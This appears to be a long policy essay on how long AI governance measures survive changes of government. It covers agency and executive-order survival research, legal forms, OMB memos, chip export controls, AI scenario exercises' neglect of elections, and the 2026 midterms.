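Many government agencies close, though scholars used to think they hardly ever did. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 count found only 27 terminations among 421 agencies, but it left out every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) avoided this problem by listing 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had closed by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62%, but the correct figure is 59%, as in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

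Lewis then estimated how different circumstances changed an agency's hazard, which is its chance of ending in a given year if it has lasted until then.

| Circumstance | Yearly risk of termination |
|---|---|
| **President from a different party than at the founding** | About 67% higher |
| **One party holds the presidency and Congress** | About twice as high |
| **Full switch from one party's control to the other's** | More than three times as high |
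| **Agency created by statute, not by executive action** | About half as high |
| **Agency has its own line in the budget** | No clear difference |

The budget result counts slightly against the view that money helped the British and American testing institutes survive. But a budget line is a crude measure of an agency's size, and the institutes' record covers only a few years.

The effect of a statute is also hard to interpret. Lewis points out that only legislators can close a statutory agency, and that such agencies win allies on congressional committees more easily. But Congress probably also writes statutes for agencies that already have wide support, so a planner who gets an idea with little support into law shouldn't expect the full benefit of a statute.

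Lewis's survival rates are too optimistic for a planner because he did not count an agency as terminated if it only changed its name or moved whole into a larger one. AISI got a new name and a narrower mission but stayed inside NIST, so it would probably count as surviving.

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) studied federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress was more likely to end, restructure or cut a programme when its party make-up differed a lot from that of the Congress that had created the programme. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said the study put a programme's risk of being ended or majorly changed at 4% to 5% a year for its first ten years. At that rate, 60% to 66% of programmes would get through their first decade intact.

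Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians close an agency only after learning how it performs, so the risk of closure can rise with the agency's age before it falls. A testing institute that survives its first change of president may therefore face a greater risk later.

### Executive orders

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) used survival analysis on executive orders from 1937 to 2013. It found that an order's lifespan depended both on features fixed when the president signed it and on later changes in the political climate. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript, reports that later orders altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. Presidents revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some overlap. They made fewer changes when they faced a hostile Congress or high public disapproval.

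Most revocations are slow. Presidents revoked only about 11% of non-ceremonial orders during the next full presidential term, and a change of party added roughly 4.5 percentage points. By that standard, the revocation of Biden's AI order was very unusual. But many executive orders are housekeeping that no successor cares about, so the average is a poor guide for prominent ones. Old housekeeping orders also distort the revocation counts. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 obsolete orders at once, and Thrower's main results are weaker when those orders are excluded.

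The pace of revocation has also changed. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. In *Trump’s executive orders can make change*, Thrower describes that month's orders as an attempt to undo much of Biden's legacy, but notes that courts can undo them.

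Some orders have effects that a successor can't reverse. Presidents have revoked about 21% of the orders that moved, released or set aside government property or staff, compared with 30% of the others. In 2015, for example, Obama recalled grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles from local police. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but the military had already scrapped much of the equipment, so the revocation made no practical difference. Similarly, if an AI order paid for published test methods, those methods would still be available after the order was revoked. An order that requires quarterly reports would leave very little once the reports stopped.

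### Why some reforms last

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* examines what happened to major reforms after Congress passed them, and argues that the lasting ones destroyed the old arrangement of interests and created a new one. For example, Congress deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978 and later closed the agency that had controlled them, and airlines then built businesses that depended on the open market. The tax reform of 1986, by contrast, removed many tax breaks but left in place the lobbyists who had won them, and Congress gradually restored many of the breaks.

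*Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) advises analysts to look for ways a policy might create its own defenders (self-reinforcing effects) or opponents (self-undermining effects). Analysts usually consider politics only to judge whether a policy can pass, and rarely ask whether it will build support afterwards.

Compute reporting gave almost no one a reason to defend it, because a few rich companies did the paperwork and the benefit went to officials who couldn't discuss what they had learned. The testing institute gave companies a government contact they wanted to keep. Chip controls have strong supporters among security officials and in Congress, but also a powerful opponent in Nvidia, which loses sales because of them.

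### How each legal form ends

The table runs roughly from the weakest form to the strongest. The speeds are typical and have exceptions.

| Form | Who can end it | How fast | How it can fade without repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pledge** | The company that made it | At once | The company stops complying and says nothing |
| **Executive order** | The president | One day | Agencies miss its deadlines |
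| **Agency memo** | The office that issued it | Weeks or months | Officials grant waivers |
| **Contract or agreement** | Usually either side, on agreed terms | Days or months | The parties let it expire |
| **Agency rule** | The agency, Congress or a court | Often a year or more | Officials postpone it or don't enforce it |
| **Statute** | Congress and the president, or a court | Months at least, often never | The president withholds money, staff or enforcement |
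| **Treaty** | In practice, the president | Often six to twelve months' notice | Governments stop cooperating |

An agency that wants to repeal an ordinary rule normally has to propose the repeal, take public comments and give reasons that will survive a court challenge. Congress can overturn a recent rule more quickly under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Simple majorities in both chambers are enough if the president signs the resolution, and the Senate minority can't filibuster it. Congress overturned one rule this way before 2017, sixteen in Trump's first term and at least sixteen more in 2025.

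Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can also overturn rules that agencies issued late in the previous one. In 2025 this covered rules from about August 2024 onwards. Commerce proposed its compute reporting rule in September 2024, so the new Congress could have overturned it even if Commerce had rushed to finalize it. Once Congress overturns a rule, the Act bars the agency from issuing one that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. Rushing to finalize the rule could therefore have made it harder for a later, more supportive government to issue a similar one.

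Contracts can make other kinds of policy more binding. Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that the government would have to change its procurement regulations for AI instructions to agencies to fully bind the companies that sell to them. Terms set this way would take more work to remove than a memo, although the government can usually end its own contracts early if it pays the costs.

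A president can weaken a statute without repealing it. In April 2024 Congress passed a bipartisan law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, and it took effect the day before Trump's inauguration. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending that instruction until a deal closed a year later.

Trump also held back money that Congress had approved. In August 2025 he asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the financial year that the money would expire before Congress had to respond. The Supreme Court let him withhold it while the case continued. By then his administration had moved what remained of the US Agency for International Development into the State Department, although no law had abolished the agency. Lewis found that statutory agencies had an advantage between 1946 and 1997,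 but it may be smaller under a president willing to act like this.

US treaties need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have withdrawn from several without asking the Senate. Even so, Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* found that treaties last significantly longer than executive agreements, which don't need that vote. It compared 7,966 treaties and executive agreements in force between 1982 and 2012, and controlled for other differences between them. Nyarko thinks presidents take on the political difficulty of getting a treaty approved when they are especially committed to the promise. If so, treaties last longer partly because presidents use them for promises they are more committed to.

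AI diplomacy has produced few agreements this strong. The Seoul Declaration and the recent understandings between the United States and China are part of a wider trend. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) describes how nonbinding texts increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements.

### The government's own use of AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued rules for their use of AI in March 2024. These rules cover uses such as software that helps decide who gets a benefit, so they have little to do with the dangers of frontier models. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), or M-24-10, sets out the rules and cites Executive Order 14110 and two statutes among its foundations.

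Trump's revocation of that order did not cancel the memo (Brookings, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*), but in his order of 23 January 2025 he told OMB to revise it (Akin Gump, *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, 2025). On 3 April, OMB issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which rescinded and replaced the old memo.

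Law firms and trade publications soon compared the two. Ropes & Gray's *White House Issues Guidance on Use and Procurement of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) covers testing and standards, Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) covers planning and transparency, and ML Strategies (2025) covers risk categories.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Result |
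|---|---|---|---|
| **Official in charge** | Chief AI officer in each agency | Same | Kept |
| **Senior oversight** | AI governance board in large agencies | Same | Kept |
| **Transparency** | Yearly inventory and published compliance plan | Same | Kept |
| **Systems needing safeguards** | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | One "high-impact" category | Merged |
| **Testing before use** | Required | Required | Kept |
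| **Impact assessment** | Required | Required, including effects on civil rights | Kept |
| **Systems that fail the rules** | Agency must stop using them | Same | Kept |
| **Discrimination** | Separate duty to find and reduce it | No separate duty | Weakened |
| **Opting out of AI decisions** | Offered where practicable | No requirement | Lost |
| **NIST standards** | General duty to follow them | Agencies may develop their own practices | Lost |
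| **Deadline for safeguards** | December 2024 | April 2026 | Delayed |

Perkins Coie concludes that the new memo preserves much of the earlier framework. The tone changed more than the structure. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk recast the chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The Federation of American Scientists worries that smaller agencies will struggle to build their own safeguards, so people's protection could depend on which agency they deal with.

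A memo is one of the easiest policies to replace, and OMB replaced this one in ten weeks, but most of its content survived. Congress had required OMB to issue guidance on the subject, so repealing the memo without replacing it would have left that requirement unmet. Brookings also traces the inventories and the risk-based approach to two orders from Trump's first term, so parts of the Biden memo continued Trump's own policy. Both administrations also wanted agencies to use more AI, and that use is easier to defend when someone has tested the systems. Most of the clauses that disappeared were ones the new administration disliked for political reasons, such as the duty on discrimination.

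### Chip export controls

Chip controls have lasted through three administrations, but less steadily. The first Trump administration restricted sales to particular Chinese companies, above all Huawei, which it put on a trade blacklist in 2019. The Biden administration kept those restrictions and in October 2022 limited sales of advanced AI chips to China as a whole. It tightened the limits a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips that fell outside them.

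A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups and capped chip exports to most of them. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would repeal the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime.

The older limits on China stayed in force, but Trump bargained over them. His administration blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December he said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for 25%. In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies over the internet, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

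An agency rule is supposed to be slow to change. Export rules are an exception because the 2018 law behind them exempts the Commerce Department from the usual public comment process and from most court challenges. They are nearly as easy to change as an executive order. The basic limits on China probably lasted because politicians in both parties supported them. The diffusion rule did not last. It was new, some chip companies and friendly governments opposed it, and no one had yet had to comply with it.

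The administration tightened, loosened and again tightened the export controls on chips within two years, with no presidential election in between. A planner could easily overlook these changes and score the policy as a success because the controls are still in place. Even a short lapse in an export ban can do lasting harm, because Commerce can't get back the chips that companies sold before it restored the ban.

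### Why ordinary base rates may mislead for AI

The survival research mostly covers things unlike AI policies. Lewis excluded offices too small to be listed in the government's official manual, which would probably rule out AISI. Berry and colleagues studied domestic programmes, many of which pay people who will complain if the money stops. An AI reporting rule or testing office has no such recipients, so its risk of being ended could well be higher.

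If programmes are most vulnerable in their first ten years, and advanced AI arrives within that time, nearly every AI policy that matters will have to survive its most vulnerable years. In the *Niskanen Center* interview, Patashnik also suggests that polarization makes it harder to build the broad coalitions that protect a policy.

On the other hand, AI can give a hostile government new reasons to act. Trump's return to pre-release testing followed a new model, and the history of farm subsidies has no equivalent. A base rate for terminations would have missed that kind of return, because researchers who study agency terminations have little reason to count agencies that return under another name.

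A planner can still start from a yearly risk of about 5% for a new programme, then raise it for an opposing president and lower it for a statute. More precision would be hard to justify, and 5% is almost certainly too low for a prominent executive order.

### The cost of durability

Rules that are hard to repeal are also hard to correct. If Congress had written Biden's compute threshold into a statute in 2023, it might still apply in 2030, long after it had gone out of date.

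The usual approach is for legislators to put the duty in a statute and let an agency set the threshold for who it covers. The European Union does this with its compute threshold, which the Commission can change without a new law. This works well as long as the agency supports the policy. A hostile agency could raise the threshold until the duty applied to nobody, even though the statute was still in force.

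Legislators can instead give a law an expiry date, which forces them to reconsider it. But then the law's supporters have to win another vote, perhaps at a bad moment. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025, during a government shutdown, even though it had support in both parties.

It makes sense to make some goals more durable than others. Trained staff, secure channels for reporting incidents and protection for whistleblowers will probably be useful however AI develops. A particular benchmark or compute threshold may be out of date in two years, so a legal form that is easier to change suits it better.

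Opponents of regulation can also use durable forms of policy. If the Senate had kept the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, a later Congress would have had to pass a new law to remove it, which would probably have required 60 votes in the Senate.

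## Why do AI scenario exercises rarely model elections?

Research on how long agencies and executive orders last should be useful to anyone who compares policies across possible futures, but people who write AI scenarios seldom use it. They vary how capable AI becomes, who controls it and how well countries cooperate, but almost never who wins the next election. Some have given sensible reasons for this, while outsiders can only guess at the others' reasons.

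### Seven exercises

Two of the exercises come from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science). GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) fed into the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updated it in June 2026. The OECD (2024), whose members are mostly rich democracies, based four scenarios on a two-by-two matrix. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, also from 2024, is a guide to the method, with examples of the variables planners commonly use. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.)

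The other three appeared in 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is one long story with two endings. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. *Advanced AI*, by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, contains five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank.

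| Exercise | What separates its futures | Elections, parties and successors |
|---|---|---|
| **GO-Science, 2023 set** | Capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics | Not among the five variables |
| **Convergence Analysis, 2024** | Commonly timelines, speed of takeoff and difficulty of alignment | Not among the examples |
| **OECD, 2024** | Safety and responsibility; inclusion and access | Not one of the two variables |
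| ***AI 2027*, 2025** | How a company and its government respond to signs of misalignment | The vice-president wins the 2028 election in one ending |
| ***AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025** | Global halt, US national project, light regulation or threats of sabotage | A halt depends on "political will" |
| **CFG, 2025** | Nine yes-or-no variables | 2024 US election considered and dropped; elections occur in some endings |
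| **GO-Science, 2026 set** | Capability, distribution, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation | Populist parties and attempts to manipulate voters appear in the stories |

None of the seven exercises uses an election to separate one future from another, though some do address politics. Both of the OECD's variables describe what the "global governance system" prioritizes, and all four of MIRI's scenarios are about what governments do. But a policy can also change because someone else takes office, which is hard to represent in any of these designs.

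This matters a good deal for the future MIRI prefers, in which countries agree to halt the development of frontier AI. MIRI's researchers think it could take decades of work before development could safely resume. A 20-year halt would have to survive five US presidential elections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the questions of how stable each strategy would be and how the world might move from one to another, so turnover would fit easily into its research agenda.

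When elections do appear in scenario exercises, they are mostly something that AI affects. In one of the GO-Science scenarios from 2026, hostile states use AI agents to talk to voters before elections, and populist parties campaign against the technology. In another, AI has become the decisive political issue. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) defines large-scale misuse partly as misuse that shifts an election result by more than 3%. In one ending of *The future of AI*, the web version of CFG's scenarios, AI systems assassinate dozens of leaders, and the winners of the emergency elections all want to build more robots.

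There are exceptions. In another of CFG's endings, a newly elected American president brings a new policy, promising to stamp out AI crime. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the sitting vice-president wins the November 2028 election. That election changes little, however, because the United States and China have already made a deal on AI and the winner comes from the outgoing administration.

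### The risk was no secret

Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, called for a new branch of AI governance research on how governments make policy. They asked what would happen to policies on AI risk if a change of administration brought a "flip-flop of ideology". They answered that a strategy had to be flexible as well as robust, because political conditions would change.

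In December 2023, Trump told supporters in Iowa that he would cancel Biden's executive order on AI, then barely a month old. The Republican Party put the promise in its platform in July 2024. The party called the order dangerous, said it hindered innovation, and proposed AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead.

GO-Science builds its scenarios from factors that are both highly important and highly uncertain. The US election met both criteria by the summer of 2024, because the polls were close and one of the two parties had said in writing which AI policy it would end. CFG began its project the following month and included the election on its first list.

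### Reasons the designers gave

CFG's published reasoning is the best direct evidence on the question. Its researchers listed parameters that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible. They set aside factors they considered too far "upstream" or "downstream", and classed the election as upstream, along with a global economic crisis and a Chinese move against Taiwan. CFG agreed that the next administration's policies would be highly influential, but thought they would act mainly through other factors, such as export controls, the release of open models and the rivalry between the United States and China.

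This is a reasonable way to describe the world of 2030, since someone who already knows that export controls are weak and open models are everywhere learns little more from knowing which president allowed it. But it is a poor test of whether a policy will last. None of the nine parameters covers whether a government still has a testing institute or a reporting rule. Each parameter is also a yes or no, so it is unclear how to code a treaty that twenty countries sign and one later leaves. And a single election can change several parameters at once, which is awkward because the method is meant to use independent ones.

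CFG's project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, so its researchers learned the result of the 2024 US presidential election partway through. That may have made them less interested in modeling the outcome, though they don't give this as a reason, and they could have modeled the 2028 election instead.

GO-Science gave a different reason. It wrote its 2023 scenarios "policy off", leaving out anything the British government might do about AI, so that departments could test their own ideas against them. Those tests wouldn't work properly if a scenario already included an intervention. GO-Science acknowledged that expecting the government to do nothing until 2030 was unrealistic. The 2026 update is also "policy off".

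The rule covers only British policy, so it can't explain why American elections are missing too. British officials have no more control over who wins in Washington than over how fast AI improves, yet the pace of AI progress is one of the variables. GO-Science mentions the American shift from safety to a "growth-first" approach when it explains why the old scenarios needed an update. Although a change of president had helped make those scenarios out of date, the new set did not add a variable for it. The global cooperation variable probably captures some of the effect.

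British officials can use a policy-off scenario to judge whether a testing institute would be useful if AI progressed rapidly, but they can't use it to predict whether the next minister would keep the institute open.

Convergence Analysis makes a related distinction between features of the world that a planner has to accept and those they can change. Which features can be changed depends on the organisation. For example, a government can negotiate an international safety standard, while a small company can only comply with it. This helps to explain why people who advise governments treat policy as the output of the exercise. But most of them have very little influence over who wins an election, so on this view they should treat the result as a fixed condition and plan around it.

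The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is also writing mainly for the government in office. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* announced a new scenario about how the US government should act as AI improves rapidly, and a playbook of policies to go with it. It also recommended testing proposals with "what if?" questions, such as what if alignment is harder than expected, the head of a company secretly wants to be a dictator, or China has time to build its own chip industry. An obvious question to add is what happens if a government follows the playbook for a year and then loses an election.

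### Is there simply no room?

Scenario methods do limit how many variables an exercise can include. Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason through about four to six before there are too many combinations to handle. It cites Hua and Belfield, who studied how well the European Union could enforce competition law under different kinds of AI development. Their variables produced 486 combinations, so they looked at each variable separately instead. CFG's nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations, and a tenth would have doubled that number.

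An exercise with room for many variables can still omit elections. Kilian and colleagues, also in Convergence Analysis' review, used 14 variables with 47 possible values between them, which makes more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used software to reduce these to four scenarios. Their variables include which region leads in AI, which international bodies exist and how well companies coordinate on safety, but not elections or parties. Limited space therefore explains why designers have to leave things out, but not why they choose to leave out elections.

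Writing a scenario as a story also limits how it can treat elections. AI Futures Project points out that a scenario has to follow one path, and that it would be awkward to write that something happens "with 38% probability". An election in a story therefore has one winner, and readers may take that as a prediction. The group's answer is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and branches, which would let it cover more than one election result.

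### Reasons that remain guesswork

**Rules against partisanship.** A US charity can lose its tax exemption if it takes part in a campaign for or against a candidate. But it may still publish nonpartisan policy analysis, and a pair of scenarios that treated both parties with equal care would probably be lawful. *AI 2027* came from a US nonprofit and described an election result without any known trouble. CFG works in Brussels, so the US rule probably doesn't apply to it.

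British civil servants must serve the current government in a way that would let them serve the next one equally well. They do prepare for turnover, and before a general election the prime minister normally allows senior officials to hold private talks with opposition parties about their plans. But GO-Science publishes its scenarios, and it would be strange to ask ministers to approve a chapter in which they lose office. I suspect this sort of caution matters more than the rules, in charities as well as in government, but there is no direct evidence for this and GO-Science gave a different reason.

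**Authors' technical backgrounds** seem at best a small part of the answer. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts from industry, academia and policymaking for its first set of scenarios. CFG's outside advisers included a former European Parliament employee and a member of the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments. People who know politics well also don't always see turnover as the shock to plan for. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025), an essay on national security, opens with three presidents whose plans were overturned by events: George W. Bush by the September 11 attacks, Barack Obama by the Arab revolutions, and Biden by Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In all three examples, the shock came from abroad and hit a sitting president.

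**Short timelines.** Someone who expects transformative AI within two years has little reason to worry about the president after next. This explanation fits *AI 2027* quite well, since the main decisions in the story come before the election, but it fits the other exercises badly. Convergence Analysis' *AI Clarity*, a 2024 research agenda, concentrates on futures where transformative AI arrives within a decade, and any ten-year period contains at least two US presidential elections. Some of CFG's stories run past 2030, and MIRI's halt could last for decades.

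Some analysts may treat elections as noise because they think a country's interests determine its AI policy, whoever is in charge. An AI Futures Project essay suggests asking whether a scenario is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests. One reader objected in the comments that this test fails with a president like Trump, whose tariffs and export policies seemed to the reader to follow ego or whim. The essay does allow that actors sometimes fail to act in their own interests, as long as the scenario's writer states the reason.

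The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Dangerous models led to the return of pre-release testing under Trump, much as the equilibrium view would suggest, but a phone call from David Sacks helped weaken it. In any case, "noise" is an odd description of an election, which has a fixed date, a few likely winners and a published programme from each. Planners routinely treat the difficulty of alignment as a variable, even though they have no comparable information about it.

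**Shared habits.** The seven exercises were also not designed independently. CFG's researchers exchanged feedback with the *AI 2027* team, joined a study group that Convergence Analysis had founded, and took early ideas for parameters from a 2021 story by Kokotajlo. GO-Science reviewed its 2023 variables for the update and kept them broadly the same. If the usual list of variables never included elections, the omission could have spread this way without anyone deciding on it. Nobody has shown that this happened, but I find it at least as plausible as the worry about tax law.

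### How climate researchers handled the same problem

CFG names the shared socioeconomic pathways as one of its models. These are five stories about how population, education, income and technology might develop up to 2100. Climate researchers wrote them in the 2010s, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, uses them in its reports. The stories leave out new climate policy by design.

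Researchers add climate policy in a second step. They take one of the five pathways, impose a limit on warming and calculate what it would take to stay within it. Because the pathways include no climate policy of their own, researchers can run the same one with and without the limit and attribute the difference to the policy. They can also compare pathways. In the one where countries become hostile to one another and technology spreads slowly, the models could not reach the strictest targets.

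Critics said this left out too much. In 2021 Wei Peng and colleagues argued in *Nature* that climate policy models needed to account for political realities such as public opinion and the quality of government institutions. Others had already begun to model these factors. In 2020 Marina Andrijevic and colleagues supplemented the five pathways with projections of how well countries would be governed. In 2022 Frances Moore and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations in which public opinion, policy and the cost of technology influenced one another. Even this work covers turnover only indirectly, because public opinion and good government aren't the same as a change of ruling party.

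The comparison with climate research partly supports GO-Science's approach, since a policy-off baseline is a respected and useful method. But climate researchers also share a set of assumptions about policy, including how soon and how widely countries cooperate. GO-Science leaves those assumptions to each department, which may or may not consider elections.

Climate modellers can also ignore a single election more easily than AI scenario writers can, because warming depends on the emissions of nearly 200 countries over many decades, and one government's reversal is a small part of the total. Most of the leading AI developers, however, are in one country. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, a single president's choices could affect most of these developers, and a later president may not have time to reverse those choices.

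### The case for leaving politics out

A good reason to keep elections out of a shared set of scenarios is that they can quickly make it out of date, and GO-Science's record provides some of the best evidence for this. Its officials wrote the first set under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government and published it under Labour, and departments across government have used it to test their policies. A version with separate branches for a Conservative and a Labour victory would have looked dated by the summer of 2024. GO-Science published the second set five weeks before Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer, and since it contains no British policy, the change of prime minister gave officials no reason to rewrite it. CFG's election variable would have been out of date when it was published, eight months after the vote.

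Leaving elections out also makes discussions clearer. If a scenario opens with the Democrats or the Republicans winning, workshop participants will probably argue about whether that is likely, or whether the writer has been fair to their side. They may never discuss what a testing institute would need if AI advanced rapidly. Simpler scenarios are also easier for busy officials to remember.

Modelling elections could also make the advice itself partisan. If a think tank published a table showing its preferred policies surviving under a Democratic president and failing under a Republican one, Republican officials would have little reason to read further, and some might conclude that the policies belong to the other party. Frances Lee found that senators divide more sharply over subjects a president has taken up, which suggests that labelling policies by party can do harm. The labels could also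 easily be wrong, as Trump's return to pre-release testing suggests.

These are strong reasons to leave party names out of the shared scenarios, but weaker reasons to leave turnover out of the tests people run with them. GO-Science recommends testing plans against unexpected shocks as well as the five futures. A department could add a shock in which a new government wants to end the policy, without naming a party or changing the scenarios.

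## How do election dates compare with forecasts of advanced AI?

Current forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI range from 2027 to 2050, so it could arrive under Trump, his successor or a later president. Election dates are much easier to predict. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and Germany, Britain and the European Union are due to hold elections that year.

### The calendar to 2030

An outgoing government keeps its powers until the handover, so planners should consider that date as well as the election date. Biden's Commerce Department issued its AI diffusion rule after the 2024 election, a week before he left office.

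| Handover | Office | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| **3 January 2027** | US Congress | Held on 3 November 2026 |
| **By mid-May 2027** | French president | April 2027, with any run-off two weeks after the first round |
| **1 June 2027** | European Council president | National leaders choose, and can give the incumbent a second term |
| **Autumn 2027** | Japanese prime minister, possibly | Ruling party's leadership vote, due by the end of September |
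| **30 May 2028** | South Korean National Assembly | April 2028 |
| **July 2028** | Half of Japan's upper house | Summer 2028 |
| **3 January 2029** | US Congress | 7 November 2028 |
| **20 January 2029** | US president | 7 November 2028 |
| **Spring 2029** | German chancellor | Between late January and late March 2029, then coalition talks |
| **July 2029** | European Parliament | June 2029 |
| **By August 2029** | British government | By 15 August 2029 |
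| **Late 2029** | European Commission | National leaders nominate its president, and Parliament votes |
| **Early 2030** | Japanese government | Lower house election due by February 2030 |
| **4 June 2030** | South Korean president | Spring 2030 |
| **3 January 2031** | US Congress | 5 November 2030 |

Several of the dates in the table are the latest the election can be held. A British or Japanese prime minister can call one earlier, and half of the leaders who left office in the year after the Seoul summit did so without losing an election. The table therefore shows the least turnover a planner should expect.

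The clustering in 2029 matters for international agreements because a treaty on AI negotiated in 2028 would be only months old when leaders in Washington, Berlin, London and Brussels reached the end of their terms. France is the exception, since Macron cannot run again in 2027 and his successor will probably still be in office in 2029.

### What the 2026 midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They had 260 of the 435 House seats by 4 December, with two races uncalled (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). They also took seven Senate seats from Republicans, giving them at least 54 of 100 (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*).

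From January, Democrats can investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). They can't make law on their own. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and up to 13 Republican senators. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to reach the president.

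It is hard to say how much AI contributed to the result. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in key races, and voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue in a poll cited in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The journalist Casey Newton also listed high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption as factors, according to *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (Newsroom America, 2026). Someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills may have no opinion about testing frontier models.

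The AI industry's money had little visible effect. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single set of national rules, started with about $100 million in August 2025 and finished with just over $20 million. Much of the spending did not go to close races between the parties. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an analysis by The Intercept, reports that 5% of direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future and its rival Public First spent $50.7 million in primaries, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores's race in Manhattan.

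White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nine defeats in twelve competitive races for the side that crypto and AI groups backed. The count mixes two industries, and the largest sum, $64 million in Ohio, came from crypto. The clearest defeat for AI groups was in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on a losing Senate candidate. In Colorado, Public First's network spent $600,000 against a Republican who lost his House seat. In such a bad year for Republicans, either result might have happened without the money.

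Policy will probably change less than control of Congress did. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Democrats plan bills on data-centre electricity costs, independent testing of advanced models and companies' liability for harm. It describes the bills as unlikely to pass while Trump is president, because he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks the chances are much better than people expect. Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year, or a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer predicts that a bill on frontier models will pass early in 2027 and that Trump might even sign it.

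Control of committees is more certain. In October, while still in the minority, senior House Democrats asked five companies to describe their security practices and report cases in which AI tools had done things their designers did not intend. From January they can compel executives to testify. That testimony could recover some of the information the government lost when compute reporting ended, without a new law.

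### What the forecasts predict

The recent forecast with the shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that all of the group's forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

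Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. This evidence is striking, but METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

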